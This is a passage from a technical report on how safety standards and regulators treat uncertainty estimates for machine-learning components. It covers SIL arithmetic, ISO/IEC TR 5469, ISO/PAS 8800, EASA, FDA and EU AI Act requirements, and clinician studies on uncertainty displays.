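A maker who states the uncertainty explicitly faces this doubt too, along with doubt about the uncertainty estimates. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of demands, and an estimator flags nine out of ten of the wrong outputs so that the machine can stop safely. Only 0.1% of demands then end in an unflagged error. If the assessor is 98% sure that the estimator works this well, and assumes that otherwise it flags nothing, the expected rate of unflagged errors is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1%, or about 0.12%. Doubt about the estimator raises the expected rate only slightly in this case, because even an estimator that flags nothing leaves the rate at the model's own 1%.

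Doubt about the model's 1% costs much more. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the machine meets conditions the tests missed, in which every output is wrong:

| Design | Expected chance of an unflagged error | Matching band |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.99% | SIL 1 |
| Estimator that fails in the missed conditions | 1.12% | SIL 1 |
| Estimator that flags nine in ten errors there too | 0.22% | SIL 2 |

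The estimator moves the figure into a better band only if it still works when the model fails. This is another reason to prefer estimates with their own source of information over the model's own scores. The improvement also requires a safe response to a flag from the estimator. A warehouse truck can stop, but an aircraft on its final approach may have no equally simple option.

The uncertainty estimator gives the assessor a separate claim to test, that it flags nine in ten errors under unfamiliar conditions. A maker who left it out would save the assessor the work of checking it, but nothing in the machine would then detect missed conditions. The 1% chance of missing them applies with or without the estimator.

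### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades AI

The calculations above assume that an ML component is allowed in a safety function. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces without changes, notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report proposes an example scheme that grades AI by what it does in the system and by how well existing methods can assure it.

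The first scale is the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a driverless warehouse truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network that detects obstacles and triggers a stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic that reports a dirty camera |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps to write the stopping software |
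| B2 | A development tool with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often the truck must stop for people |
| D | Isolated from the safety function, with no effect on it | A task scheduler on a separate computer |

The second scale is the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but developers can identify extra methods to reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient.

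What a maker can do depends on both grades. Existing standards apply to Class I at every usage level, and to every class at Level D. For Class II at Levels A1 to C, the maker needs an "appropriate set of requirements", based on existing standards and additional techniques for AI. For Class III at those levels, the report describes no way to proceed. It also limits learning at Levels A1 to C to the development stage, so only isolated AI at Level D may learn in service.

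A single component can contain parts of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. The network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple model may also be Class I if engineers have set its parameters by hand, or extracted and verified them.

The report's two main examples are a neural network that interprets a car's camera images and one that triggers a warehouse robot's protective stop. Both are Level A1. They are also both Class II, because the report can list methods for each property the network should have. For instance, developers can specify the car's training data by requiring two people to label every image independently and a third to label a random 10%.

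This is fairly easy to satisfy. A list of methods doesn't show whether they reduce the failure rate to one in 100 or one in 10,000, and the scheme doesn't mention SILs. A network for a SIL 1 function and one for a SIL 3 function could both be Level A1 and Class II, so the maker would have to work out how much stricter the requirements for the SIL 3 network should be.

The report includes both ways of handling uncertainty. For a component judged from outside, it describes statistical evaluation. This can't set a hard upper limit on the error rate, but it can give a confidence interval if test conditions resemble use. The report suggests testing rare but dangerous events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. Makers can use such statistics to justify both Class II and Class III technology, although the scheme offers no complete route for Class III.

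The report allows acceptance criteria to include limits on estimated uncertainty, as part of an overall argument that the risk is acceptable. It lists uncertainty wrappers as one way to detect bad outputs, either for automatic decisions or to help a person decide whether an output is valid. It also adapts graceful degradation, a technique from IEC 61508, so that a system can reduce its functions when an output becomes less certain. But it warns that a model's own confidence needs careful calibration. In the car example, the report raises how to treat confidence in deep learning as a question to resolve, but gives no numerical answer.

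### The new edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440

A technical report offers information rather than binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide the requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance, and the third will give examples. According to BSI, the scope covers AI within a safety function, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI used to develop safety functions. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

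The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC (2026) lists the final vote on the general part as closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC gives the same date for the software part. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published one.

The new edition uses the classes from TR 5469 to clarify how the standard applies to AI. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the general part applies to Class I software as it stands, and to Class II software only together with the requirements of TS 22440. The scope doesn't list Class III software. A note adds that SILs can apply to hardware running software of any class, so a Class III model could run on a SIL 3 computer without any SIL 3 claim for the model itself.

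The draft of the software part is less clear. Its scope, as BSI gives it, names Classes I, II and III together and refers to TS 22440 only in a note. Read literally, the scope would include models for which, according to TR 5469, no adequate methods are known. The final text may resolve this conflict. The new edition could also appear before the specification on which its Class II rule depends.

### Whether an ML component can carry a SIL

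None of these documents assigns a SIL to an ML component alone. A SIL applies to a complete safety function. For the warehouse truck, that function includes the camera, the network, the stopping logic and the brakes. The draft general part can apply to one element of the function, but it doesn't give that element a final SIL. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element achieves.

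Under the draft wording of the general part, a function that contains an ML component could reach a SIL if the component is Class II and the maker also meets TS 22440. The 2010 edition has no comparable route, so a maker using it today would have to persuade an assessor case by case. It is usually safer to keep the model at Level C or D and assign the SIL to a conventional guard. For the truck, that guard could be a laser scanner with simple stopping logic, while the network plans routes that keep the truck away from people.

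Explicit uncertainty can support a case for Class II, since a tested estimator is one of the extra methods a maker can cite. It can also lower the expected rate of unflagged errors. But it doesn't automatically change a model's class, and neither TR 5469 nor the published scope of the new edition provides for a higher SIL for stating uncertainty.

A learned estimator would need its own grades. If it determines whether the truck accepts the network's output, it is arguably at Level A1, like the network. If it only reports problems to maintenance staff, A2 fits better, although TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change when safety depends on a diagnostic. The decision tree in an uncertainty wrapper is easier to review than a network, which might bring it closer to Class I. But TR 5469 warns that decision trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications, and a tree eight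 questions deep can have 256 leaves.

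## What standards and regulators ask to be shown

Stating a component's uncertainty does not raise its SIL under the general safety standards. Rules for particular industries give more detail about what a maker must disclose and to whom. Most of this information goes to engineers and assessors before the machine enters service, and much less has to reach other software or the operator while the machine is running.

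### Three standards for one car

A carmaker that uses a trained model to recognise road signs may have to work with three ISO documents. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard that defines ASILs, covers malfunctions such as a broken camera cable or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. For example, low sun can blind a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both standards for AI.

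Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, reduce the division of work between three standards to one question each. Under ISO 26262, an assessor asks whether engineers implemented the specified function correctly, and under ISO 21448, whether that function is safe enough in the first place. ISO/PAS 8800 adds the question of whether anyone can trust the AI system's decisions.

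Different parts of a single component can also fall under different standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model and the AI system as a whole fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while the complete vehicle function and every part that isn't an AI model stay under ISO 26262. The code that resizes a camera image before the model receives it therefore comes under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system. Some functions need only two of the documents. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which is outside ISO 21448 because it doesn't depend on awareness of the car's surroundings.

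Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the model estimates 70% when the battery is at 95%, charging may continue too long, and in the extreme case the battery can overheat uncontrollably. A conventional monitor therefore reads the voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. The model gives a percentage with no measure of uncertainty. The assessor instead examines the monitor, the training data and the results of fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt the sensor readings.

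This is the guard design described earlier. Skoglund and colleagues point out that if the monitor can't handle all of the model's failures, the model must still meet some safety requirements itself. In the battery example, these include detecting an output that is stuck at a plausible value. A reading stuck at 70% would pass any check that only compares it with the permitted range of 0 to 100%.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

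ISO concedes that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the risk from AI acceptably low, because AI's uses are too varied and the technology is changing too quickly. Each maker must build an assurance argument for its own project. Clause 8 covers the context of that argument, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument.

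An annex gives an example argument. In the draft version, ISO included assurance claim points for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence. The annex is informative, so a maker can follow the specification without using it.

Clause 9 covers how to turn safety requirements for the car into requirements for its AI system. One part deals with refining requirements "to manage uncertainty". The underlying problem, Mickle and Nelson explain in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, is that engineers may be unable to compute an ML component's probability of error because its possible inputs are too complex.

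In their example, the original requirement is that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive images must be below one in a million per hour. The refined version requires the network to complete a stated number of driving hours without such a double miss, and requires the maker to show that the pedestrians the network encountered were diverse enough.

The first part is the failure-free test described earlier. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours of driving, or roughly a year for 1,000 cars that each drive eight hours a day. The second part is included because that test would provide little evidence about wheelchair users if the cars never met one. Neither part requires the network to report its uncertainty about a particular pedestrian, so the clause, at least in this example, is about failure-rate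 and assurance uncertainty.

The draft gives output uncertainty a smaller role, listing "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models" among the training measures in another informative annex, alongside tuning, data augmentation and others. A maker can choose this measure but, as with any other, then has to argue that its combination of measures is effective.

### BSI's stop-sign example

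The British standards body BSI published a worked example that shows what this paperwork looks like for a detector of traffic signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts with the number of stop signs that a self-driving vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, the frame rate and the braking distance, the engineers derive three safety requirements:

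- The component must detect a stop sign in the correct place in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must locate a sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position.

An assessor would also want to know how the missed frames are distributed across signs, which the 95% figure doesn't show. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, or 58 frames at ten frames a second. If the missed frames are spread evenly, the component misses about three frames for each sign and the car still stops. But a component that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also scores 95%. The requirement should limit how many frames the component may miss for any one sign, because the analysis began with missed signs, not missed frames.

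The second requirement is ambiguous. It probably means that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. At ten frames a second, this would still allow a false detection every ten seconds on average, so the vehicle would need to combine several frames before braking, which Hawkins's design allows for. Read literally, the requirement could also forbid the component to report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence. That would be a much weaker requirement, on the component's stated uncertainty, because a false detection reported with 98% confidence would be acceptable.

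Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that engineers can use in training, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. To calculate average precision, testers sort the detections by confidence score and measure how many are correct as they accept progressively lower scores. They then average the results over the classes of sign to get the mAP. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, so the mAP also depends on how accurately the boxes are placed.

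This test uses the model's scores but doesn't check whether they are calibrated. Only their order matters, so halving every score would not change the mAP. Testers would also see scores that the rest of the car might never receive. In Hawkins's description, the component passes on boxes and labels, which the object-tracking software combines with information from other sources.

The case also has a robustness requirement that the detector reach the same 0.90 under varying conditions, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. If every combination were viable, it would have to cover 74,304 pairs of class and combination, which is more than the number of images.

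The dataset had too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers added synthetic ones. They used generative AI to create the rain and glare images, and checked a random sample for relevance and accuracy. An assessor would still need a reason to believe that synthetic rain causes the same mistakes as real rain. The original images came from Germany, but the vehicle was intended for Britain, so the engineers removed signs that don't occur on British roads. They also merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data.

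People who had not helped develop the model created the final verification data. They added extreme and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The selected model kept an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, on a scale of artificial image disturbance. It did not meet the requirement above that level.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the maker of an AI system to tell the people developing the rest of the vehicle if the system fails to meet its requirements, or meets them only for some inputs. They can then restrict driving in fog, add another sensor or renegotiate the requirement. In Hawkins's design, software in front of the model may also reject an image that is too dark or noisy, which can trigger a safe state. Like an uncertainty wrapper's quality factors, this rejection reflects the conditions rather than the model's confidence in its answer.

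An assessor would receive a definition of the inputs, the safety requirements, known weaknesses, dataset analyses, a development log and the verification results. A developer could supply all of these for a model that never reports its uncertainty, and so could still follow the example. Hawkins doesn't cover every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, but nothing he covers would require the model to output a probability to the car or the driver.

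The hardest step is also the least explained. Hawkins doesn't say how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are permissible, or show how that number leads to 95% of frames. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its AI components. They argue that existing standards don't supply this breakdown for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. If so, a maker could lack a good reason for choosing 95% even if it carefully documented everything that follows from that figure.

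ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, though a carmaker can write it into a supplier's contract. ISO is preparing a full International Standard, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts. In March 2026, ISO abandoned an earlier proposal for a second part of the existing specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. According to ISO, work began in June 2026 on a report applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and on another report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second report might eventually give assessors a common way to judge figures such as 95% or 0.90.

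### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case that must cover the whole product and that the maker must submit to independent assessment. The standard lists many topics, including machine learning, that the argument must address or that the maker should consider, but it does not prescribe a particular design or a maximum accident rate. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it.

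It also calls for the safety performance indicators used in the earlier traffic-cone example. For a sign recogniser, an indicator might be the number of times per 1,000 km that the speed limit read by the camera differs from the one on the map.

A model with internal uncertainty can have indicators of this kind, because the comparison uses only its answers. A maker that uses a model's confidence scores to decide when to slow the car would also need an indicator for the scores, such as how often answers scored above 0.95 are wrong. Stating the uncertainty creates another claim to monitor, but it also gives the maker an earlier warning, since scores may fall in a new city before the car makes many mistakes there.

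### Aviation

Joyce and colleagues recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim measure for other industries, including aerospace, because little of its content is specific to cars. Aviation has been developing its own rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them as part of a team, but leaves more autonomous systems for later.

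EASA is much more explicit than the road-vehicle documents about what should happen in operation. Applicants should monitor the system's inputs to check that they stay within the conditions for which its performance is assured, and monitor its outputs against performance limits. Users should be told of any deviation and have instructions for dealing with it. Where users need explanations, EASA also wants the system to indicate how reliable its output is.

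For a camera system that helps a pilot line up with a runway, the input monitor might detect fog. The output monitor might find that the estimated corners don't fit the runway's shape, as in the landing system described earlier. Both checks can run outside the model, so the model would not have to output its uncertainty, but the surrounding system would still have to warn somebody.

The number and strictness of EASA's objectives depend on how much authority the AI has and on the development assurance level (DAL) of its function. A maker therefore has to show more for a function at a higher DAL, as with conventional software. A separate monitor can help with the safety assessment, but it needs evidence suited to its own role, as in the design where a DAL A monitor supervises a DAL C function.

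The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, EASA took the first formal step towards rules by proposing detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, along with acceptable means of compliance (NPA 2025-07). An applicant can normally propose a different means but has to persuade EASA that it works. The proposal was general, and EASA planned a second one to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

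Industry has been writing a companion standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The draft covered models trained by supervised learning and frozen before entry into service. It was designed to fit aviation's existing process, in which a safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems determines the DAL.

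ARP6983/ED-324 mainly covers the development process, so most of its evidence would go to the certification authority. Like similar aviation standards, it would bind an applicant only if the applicant chose it, or agreed with the authority to use it, as a means of compliance. A model with internal uncertainty could fit such a process if the system's architecture handled the model's errors in some other way.

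### Medical devices

Unlike a driver, a clinician may be able to use uncertainty information by ordering another scan or asking a colleague. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software addresses the information that users need. It also covers a device's whole life and what its maker should include in an application to sell it.

In draft guidance, the FDA recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI, describe the model's inputs and outputs, and explain how the output fits into clinical work. It also recommends including performance figures with confidence intervals, results for relevant groups of patients, and known limitations. FDA reviewers receive far more information, including details of the training and test data. The FDA treats missing or confusing information as a possible source of harm, which the maker should manage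 like other risks.

Confidence intervals express failure-rate uncertainty. Suppose a device finds 230 of 250 tumours in a test. Its label could give a sensitivity of 92%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 95%. These figures are the same for a blurred scan as for a sharp one, so a clinician needs an estimate of output uncertainty, or at least a warning about image quality, to learn that the device is less reliable on the blurred scan.

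The maker has some freedom over which to provide, because FDA guidance is not binding and a draft does not represent the agency's final position. The maker of a device with only internal uncertainty could follow the labelling recommendations by testing the device well and describing its limits clearly. The reviewer might still ask for more if a safe clinical decision depended on knowing which outputs were doubtful. Experiments would be needed to show whether clinicians make better decisions when they have that information.

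### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but Articles 13 to 15 apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, these include AI that is a safety component of a medical device or machine, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The articles don't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, but the EU must take the same requirements into account when it writes rules under its vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's 2025 proposal is partly a response to this obligation.

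Article 13 requires that deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, get enough information to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the measures used, and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For the tumour detector, they could list a sensitivity of 92%, with a warning that it falls when a patient moves during the scan.

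Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output or stop the system where appropriate. The provider must also take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

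None of the three articles requires a probability with each output. A provider that does not report uncertainty with each output could instead state the model's accuracy in the instructions, list the circumstances that make errors more likely and train staff to recognise them. A radiographer can see, for example, that a patient has moved, but nobody can tell from a scan that the training data contained few patients with the same rare condition. If overseers have no other sign that such an output is doubtful, the provider will find it harder to explain how they would know to disregard it.

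Under the 2024 text of the Act, the application date was 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products and 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 August 2028 and the second to no later than 2 December 2027. Providers should plan by the amended text, since many older guides give only the original dates.

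### Standards for uncertainty itself

A regulator that wanted makers to state output uncertainty would need an agreed description of a good estimate. DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), is an attempt by the German standards body DIN to provide one, and is free to download. A consortium developed it on the initiative of the German engineering company IABG, and the deputy chairman came from Fraunhofer IESE, where researchers developed the uncertainty wrapper.

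DIN sets out requirements and recommendations under twelve headings. Several cover problems discussed earlier, including calibration, overconfidence, statistical confidence and the factors that affect uncertainty. Separate headings cover whether people can understand the results and whether they can understand the method. Understanding the results matters most to an operator who sees "3% uncertainty" on a screen, while understanding the method matters most to an assessor who has to decide whether to believe that figure. The last heading, system integration, concerns the rest of the machine.

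The document's two worked examples are a traffic-sign recogniser with an uncertainty wrapper and a drone that combines several sources of information to land. Kulaga's *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* explains that a detector that returns only the landing pad's coordinates gives the drone no basis for stopping the landing. If the detector also returns an uncertainty, the drone can stop and hand control to a human operator when that uncertainty is too high.

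A maker can't use DIN SPEC 92005 to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Its published scope excludes the uncertainty criteria necessary for safety functions, such as detecting people in a hazardous area, and for assistance systems. The omission is understandable, because the acceptable level depends on the consequences of an error. Kulaga gives the example of a car park where a camera reads number plates and drivers have to take a paper ticket when the model is unsure. A confident error there gives somebody trouble paying, whereas a machine that is confidently wrong about a person in front of it could kill them.

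A manufacturer could follow DIN SPEC 92005 to produce a calibrated uncertainty of 3%, then follow ISO/PAS 8800 to build a well-organised argument around it, and still not know whether 3% is good enough. The acceptable limit has to come from the risk analysis for the machine.

Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* presents the wrapper as one way to implement the requirements. The model can therefore remain closed. A supplier might deliver a recogniser that outputs only "80", and the carmaker could add the wrapper. The component as a whole would then have explicit uncertainty, even though the model inside it did not. If no part of the component estimated uncertainty, there would be nothing to assess against the document.

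An international successor, IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, is under way. The proposed document has much the same structure, from terminology and applications to methods, requirements and examples. It covers AI systems in general, not only machine learning, and every stage of their life cycle. The proposal refers to a need for "objectively verifiable criteria" and states that related documents, including TR 5469 and TS 22440, don't cover the subject in detail.

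ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* became a registered project on 6 August 2024, as TS 25223, and was still at that first stage in June 2026. Its proposed scope doesn't repeat DIN's exclusion of criteria for safety functions, but it doesn't commit ISO/IEC to setting such criteria either. The project was assigned to the joint working group on functional safety and AI systems, which should at least be well placed to connect an uncertainty estimate with what a safety function needs.

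### The requirements compared

In the last column, "yes" means that a maker could comply without reporting the uncertainty of individual outputs, as long as its other evidence was good enough.

| Document | What the maker must or should show | Main recipient | Binding? | Could a model with only internal uncertainty comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | That the function is safe despite malfunctions | Assessor | Voluntary, often contractual | Yes, but the model also needs ISO/PAS 8800 |
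| ISO 21448 | That limits of the sensors and specification leave an acceptable risk | Assessor | Voluntary, often contractual | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument, test results and known weaknesses | Assessor and the vehicle's engineers | Voluntary | Yes |
| UL 4600 | A safety case and measurements from service | Assessor | Voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it | Yes, if the maker can detect failures another way |
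| EASA concept paper and 2025 proposal | Development evidence, monitoring of inputs and outputs, warnings of deviations | Authority, other software and operator | The paper is guidance and the proposal was a step towards rules | The model could, but the system around it needs monitors |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Evidence of development suited to the DAL | Authority | Only as an agreed means of compliance | Probably, with protection elsewhere in the system |
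| FDA draft guidance | Performance with confidence intervals, limitations and clear labelling | Reviewer and clinician | No | Yes, unless safe use depends on identifying doubtful outputs |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Accuracy, limitations and the means for human oversight | Deployer, operator and assessor | Yes, for high-risk systems from the application date | Yes, if people can oversee it effectively without such estimates |
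| DIN SPEC 92005 | A sound, understandable estimate of uncertainty | Other software, operator or assessor, depending on use | Voluntary | Only with an estimator outside the model |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Similar requirements for AI systems in general | Not yet settled | Not yet published | Probably only with an estimator outside the model |

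## What experts do with the uncertainty they are shown

Operators and assessors use uncertainty for different decisions, so a display that helps one group may not help the other. A clinician may have a minute or two to decide whether to believe one output, and a driver has seconds. An assessor may have weeks, but has to judge an argument about all the outputs together.

### An inspectable system for eye disease

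*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that gives clinicians more than a score to inspect. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built it to analyse optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, three-dimensional images of the back of the eye. One network turns the scan into a map of 15 classes, including healthy tissues, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. A second network uses only this map to produce a probability for each diagnosis and suggest one of four referrals, from "urgent" to "observation only".

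Parts of a scan can be ambiguous, so the researchers trained five versions of the first network, each of which draws a complete map. The maps agree where the image is clear and may differ where it isn't. A clinician can switch between them or watch them as a video.

Suppose the system suggests an urgent referral because the map shows fluid under the retina. The clinician can check the same place on the scan for fluid. If only two of the five maps show it, the suggestion may depend on a blurred patch, and a repeat scan might show whether the fluid is there. The clinician can't check how the second network got from the map to the diagnosis. The five maps can also share a mistake, because the networks that produced them all learned from the same hand-labelled scans.

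The intermediate map did not make the system less accurate. In a test on 997 patients, the system suggested the wrong referral for 5.5%, the same error rate as an end-to-end network the researchers trained to go straight from scan to referral. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scan.

The maps were most informative when the system failed. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the system suggested the wrong referral for 46.6% of 116 patients, and its five maps differed strongly. A clinician who looked at them would have had good reason to distrust the referral. De Fauw and colleagues then retrained the first network with 152 scans from the new machine and left the second unchanged, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. On scans from a third type of machine, the error rate was 16.4% before retraining. With this milder failure, the disagreement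 between maps might be harder to notice.

### The safety argument for the maps

*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents parts of an assurance argument for this system in GSN. Picardi and Habli claim that the first network produces detailed maps that people can interpret, and they argue this separately for clear and ambiguous regions. For clear regions, the evidence is that the maps match ones that ophthalmologists drew by hand. For ambiguous regions, the evidence is the displayed uncertainty itself, in the form of videos of alternative maps.

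The videos show that the system produces alternatives, but not that clinicians understand them or make better decisions with them. Picardi and Habli acknowledge this gap by marking the claim that clinicians can readily view the map as undeveloped, using GSN's small diamond. They also point out that transparency extends only to the map, not to the diagnosis, and that their argument doesn't directly address patient safety.

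The argument includes the system's results on two types of scanner after retraining. An assessor should also ask for the 46.6% figure, because it shows what could happen if a hospital bought a scanner that the training data didn't cover.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues later developed a reusable pattern for such arguments in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Its main claim is that the model meets its safety requirements in a defined setting, which is more useful to an assessor than a claim that the model performs as well as experts. In their example, the maker also argues that the model is interpretable enough, by specifying what people need to be able to interpret and demonstrating that the model meets that requirement. For the retinal system, a convincing demonstration would include a test with clinicians.

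### What optometrists did with the maps

*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 30 optometrists at Moorfields. Each optometrist diagnosed 30 cases: ten without AI, ten with the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis, and ten with the probabilities and a tissue map. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 40% the AI gave a high probability to more than one diagnosis, and in 20% it disagreed with the reference diagnosis.

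| What the optometrists saw | Diagnoses that matched the reference |
|---|---|
| Scan, photograph and basic patient details | 242 of 300 (81%) |
| The same, plus the AI's probabilities | 224 of 300 (75%) |
| The same, plus the AI's probabilities and a tissue map | 204 of 300 (68%) |

The first drop is weak evidence, because it is not statistically significant without the three cases of one condition. The second is clearer (p ≈ 0.01). The optometrists still reported more trust in the AI when they saw the maps. The researchers counted the AI's own diagnosis as correct in 70% of the cases, so optometrists who saw everything did slightly worse than the AI alone and much worse than optometrists working without it.

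The second drop came from cases the AI had diagnosed correctly, so blindly following the AI doesn't explain it. In those cases, the optometrists were right 199 times out of 210 without a map but only 174 times with one. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, they were right 25 times out of 90 without a map and 30 times with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Two cases account for 16 of those 25 lost answers. In one, the eye was normal but the map marked traces of a thin membrane on the retina, and seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In the other, the map marked small pockets of fluid, and 11 diagnosed wet macular degeneration instead of dry. The people who labelled the training maps had marked every trace of membrane or fluid, whether or not it mattered to the patient. The second network had learned from clinical diagnoses which traces to disregard, but the optometrists did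 not have that context. Carmichael and colleagues add that even specialists could defend the alternative diagnoses, so some of these "errors" may reflect an imperfect reference.

The map in this experiment averaged the five alternatives, so the optometrists never saw where the five disagreed. The result is a reason for caution about displaying an intermediate step, but it does not show whether clinicians would have done better with the alternatives that Picardi and Habli cite as evidence.

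### More trust and better decisions

Operators have well-calibrated trust in a component if they rely on it more when it is more likely to be right. A rise in average trust doesn't show that they do this.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians gave 270 assessments of AI-drawn outlines on spinal scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their time per review fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among the least experienced doctors, from 2.8 to 3.7. The faster reviews were safe if the outlines were good, but if some were bad, the physicians may have checked them less carefully than they should have. Separate trust scores for good and bad outlines would be needed to tell which happened.

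*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) looked at correct and incorrect predictions separately. Its method compresses a patient's data, reconstructs it and measures the error in each feature, such as age or smoking. It then weights each error by how much that feature influenced the prediction. The weighted errors add up to an uncertainty score, and each one shows how much its feature contributed to that score.

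In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist responded that yes or no was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. In a user study with medical experts, explaining the sources of uncertainty in this way, rather than showing uncertainty scores alone, raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones. The experts' trust was therefore better calibrated, but a better decision would also require someone to find out how much the man smoked and act on the answer.

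Confidence can rise without a clear gain in accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians made diagnoses with and without an AI aid whose predictions they could inspect. With the aid, their accuracy did not improve significantly, but their confidence did (p = 0.018). On a five-point scale, it rose from 3.0 to 3.7 among junior clinicians and from 3.5 to 3.7 among senior ones. The paper describes clinicians' ability to separate their confidence from the model's raw accuracy as an advantage, but the added confidence helps patients only if the clinicians had been too cautious before.

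*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a similar pattern among trainee radiologists reading mammograms. After seeing the AI's output, they changed their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2% of readings, but changed the classification in only 9.7%. No comparison group reread the images without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing them twice.

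### Scores, sets and withheld answers

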